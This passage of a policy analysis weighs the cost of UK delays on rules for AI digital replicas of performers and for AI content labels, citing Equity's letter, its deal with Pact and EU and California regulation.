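Critics argue that people are being harmed while ministers prepare. Equity's signatories say in their letter that replicas are already damaging performers' livelihoods. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that governments "risk being left behind" by AI and called for immediate action, though its report covered much more than replicas. Neither the letter nor the report estimates how much harm a few months' delay would cause.

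Contracts are a more specific reason to hurry. If a UK law applied only to new contracts, as the Danish changes would, it would not cover any signed before it took effect. If Equity's members accepted the deal with Pact, it will set the terms for replicas in film and television until the end of 2029. The union failed to get safeguards on deleting replicas, according to a Deadline report cited by Inquisitr. Other businesses are also making plans. On 26 November, *Digital replicas in the UK* (Moore, Gray and Catchpole, 2026) set out what companies should consider if they want to make money from people's names, images and likenesses.

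Delay matters less for labels, because the EU and California are already regulating the largest companies. A taskforce that started in early 2027 could study how those rules work before making proposals. But companies are designing their labels for those laws now, and may be reluctant to change them for a voluntary British code.

The delay to the replica consultation is more serious, because neither Equity's agreement with producers nor the Ministry of Justice's call for evidence would replace the consultation. Each month of delay will probably add a month to the wait for any new right.
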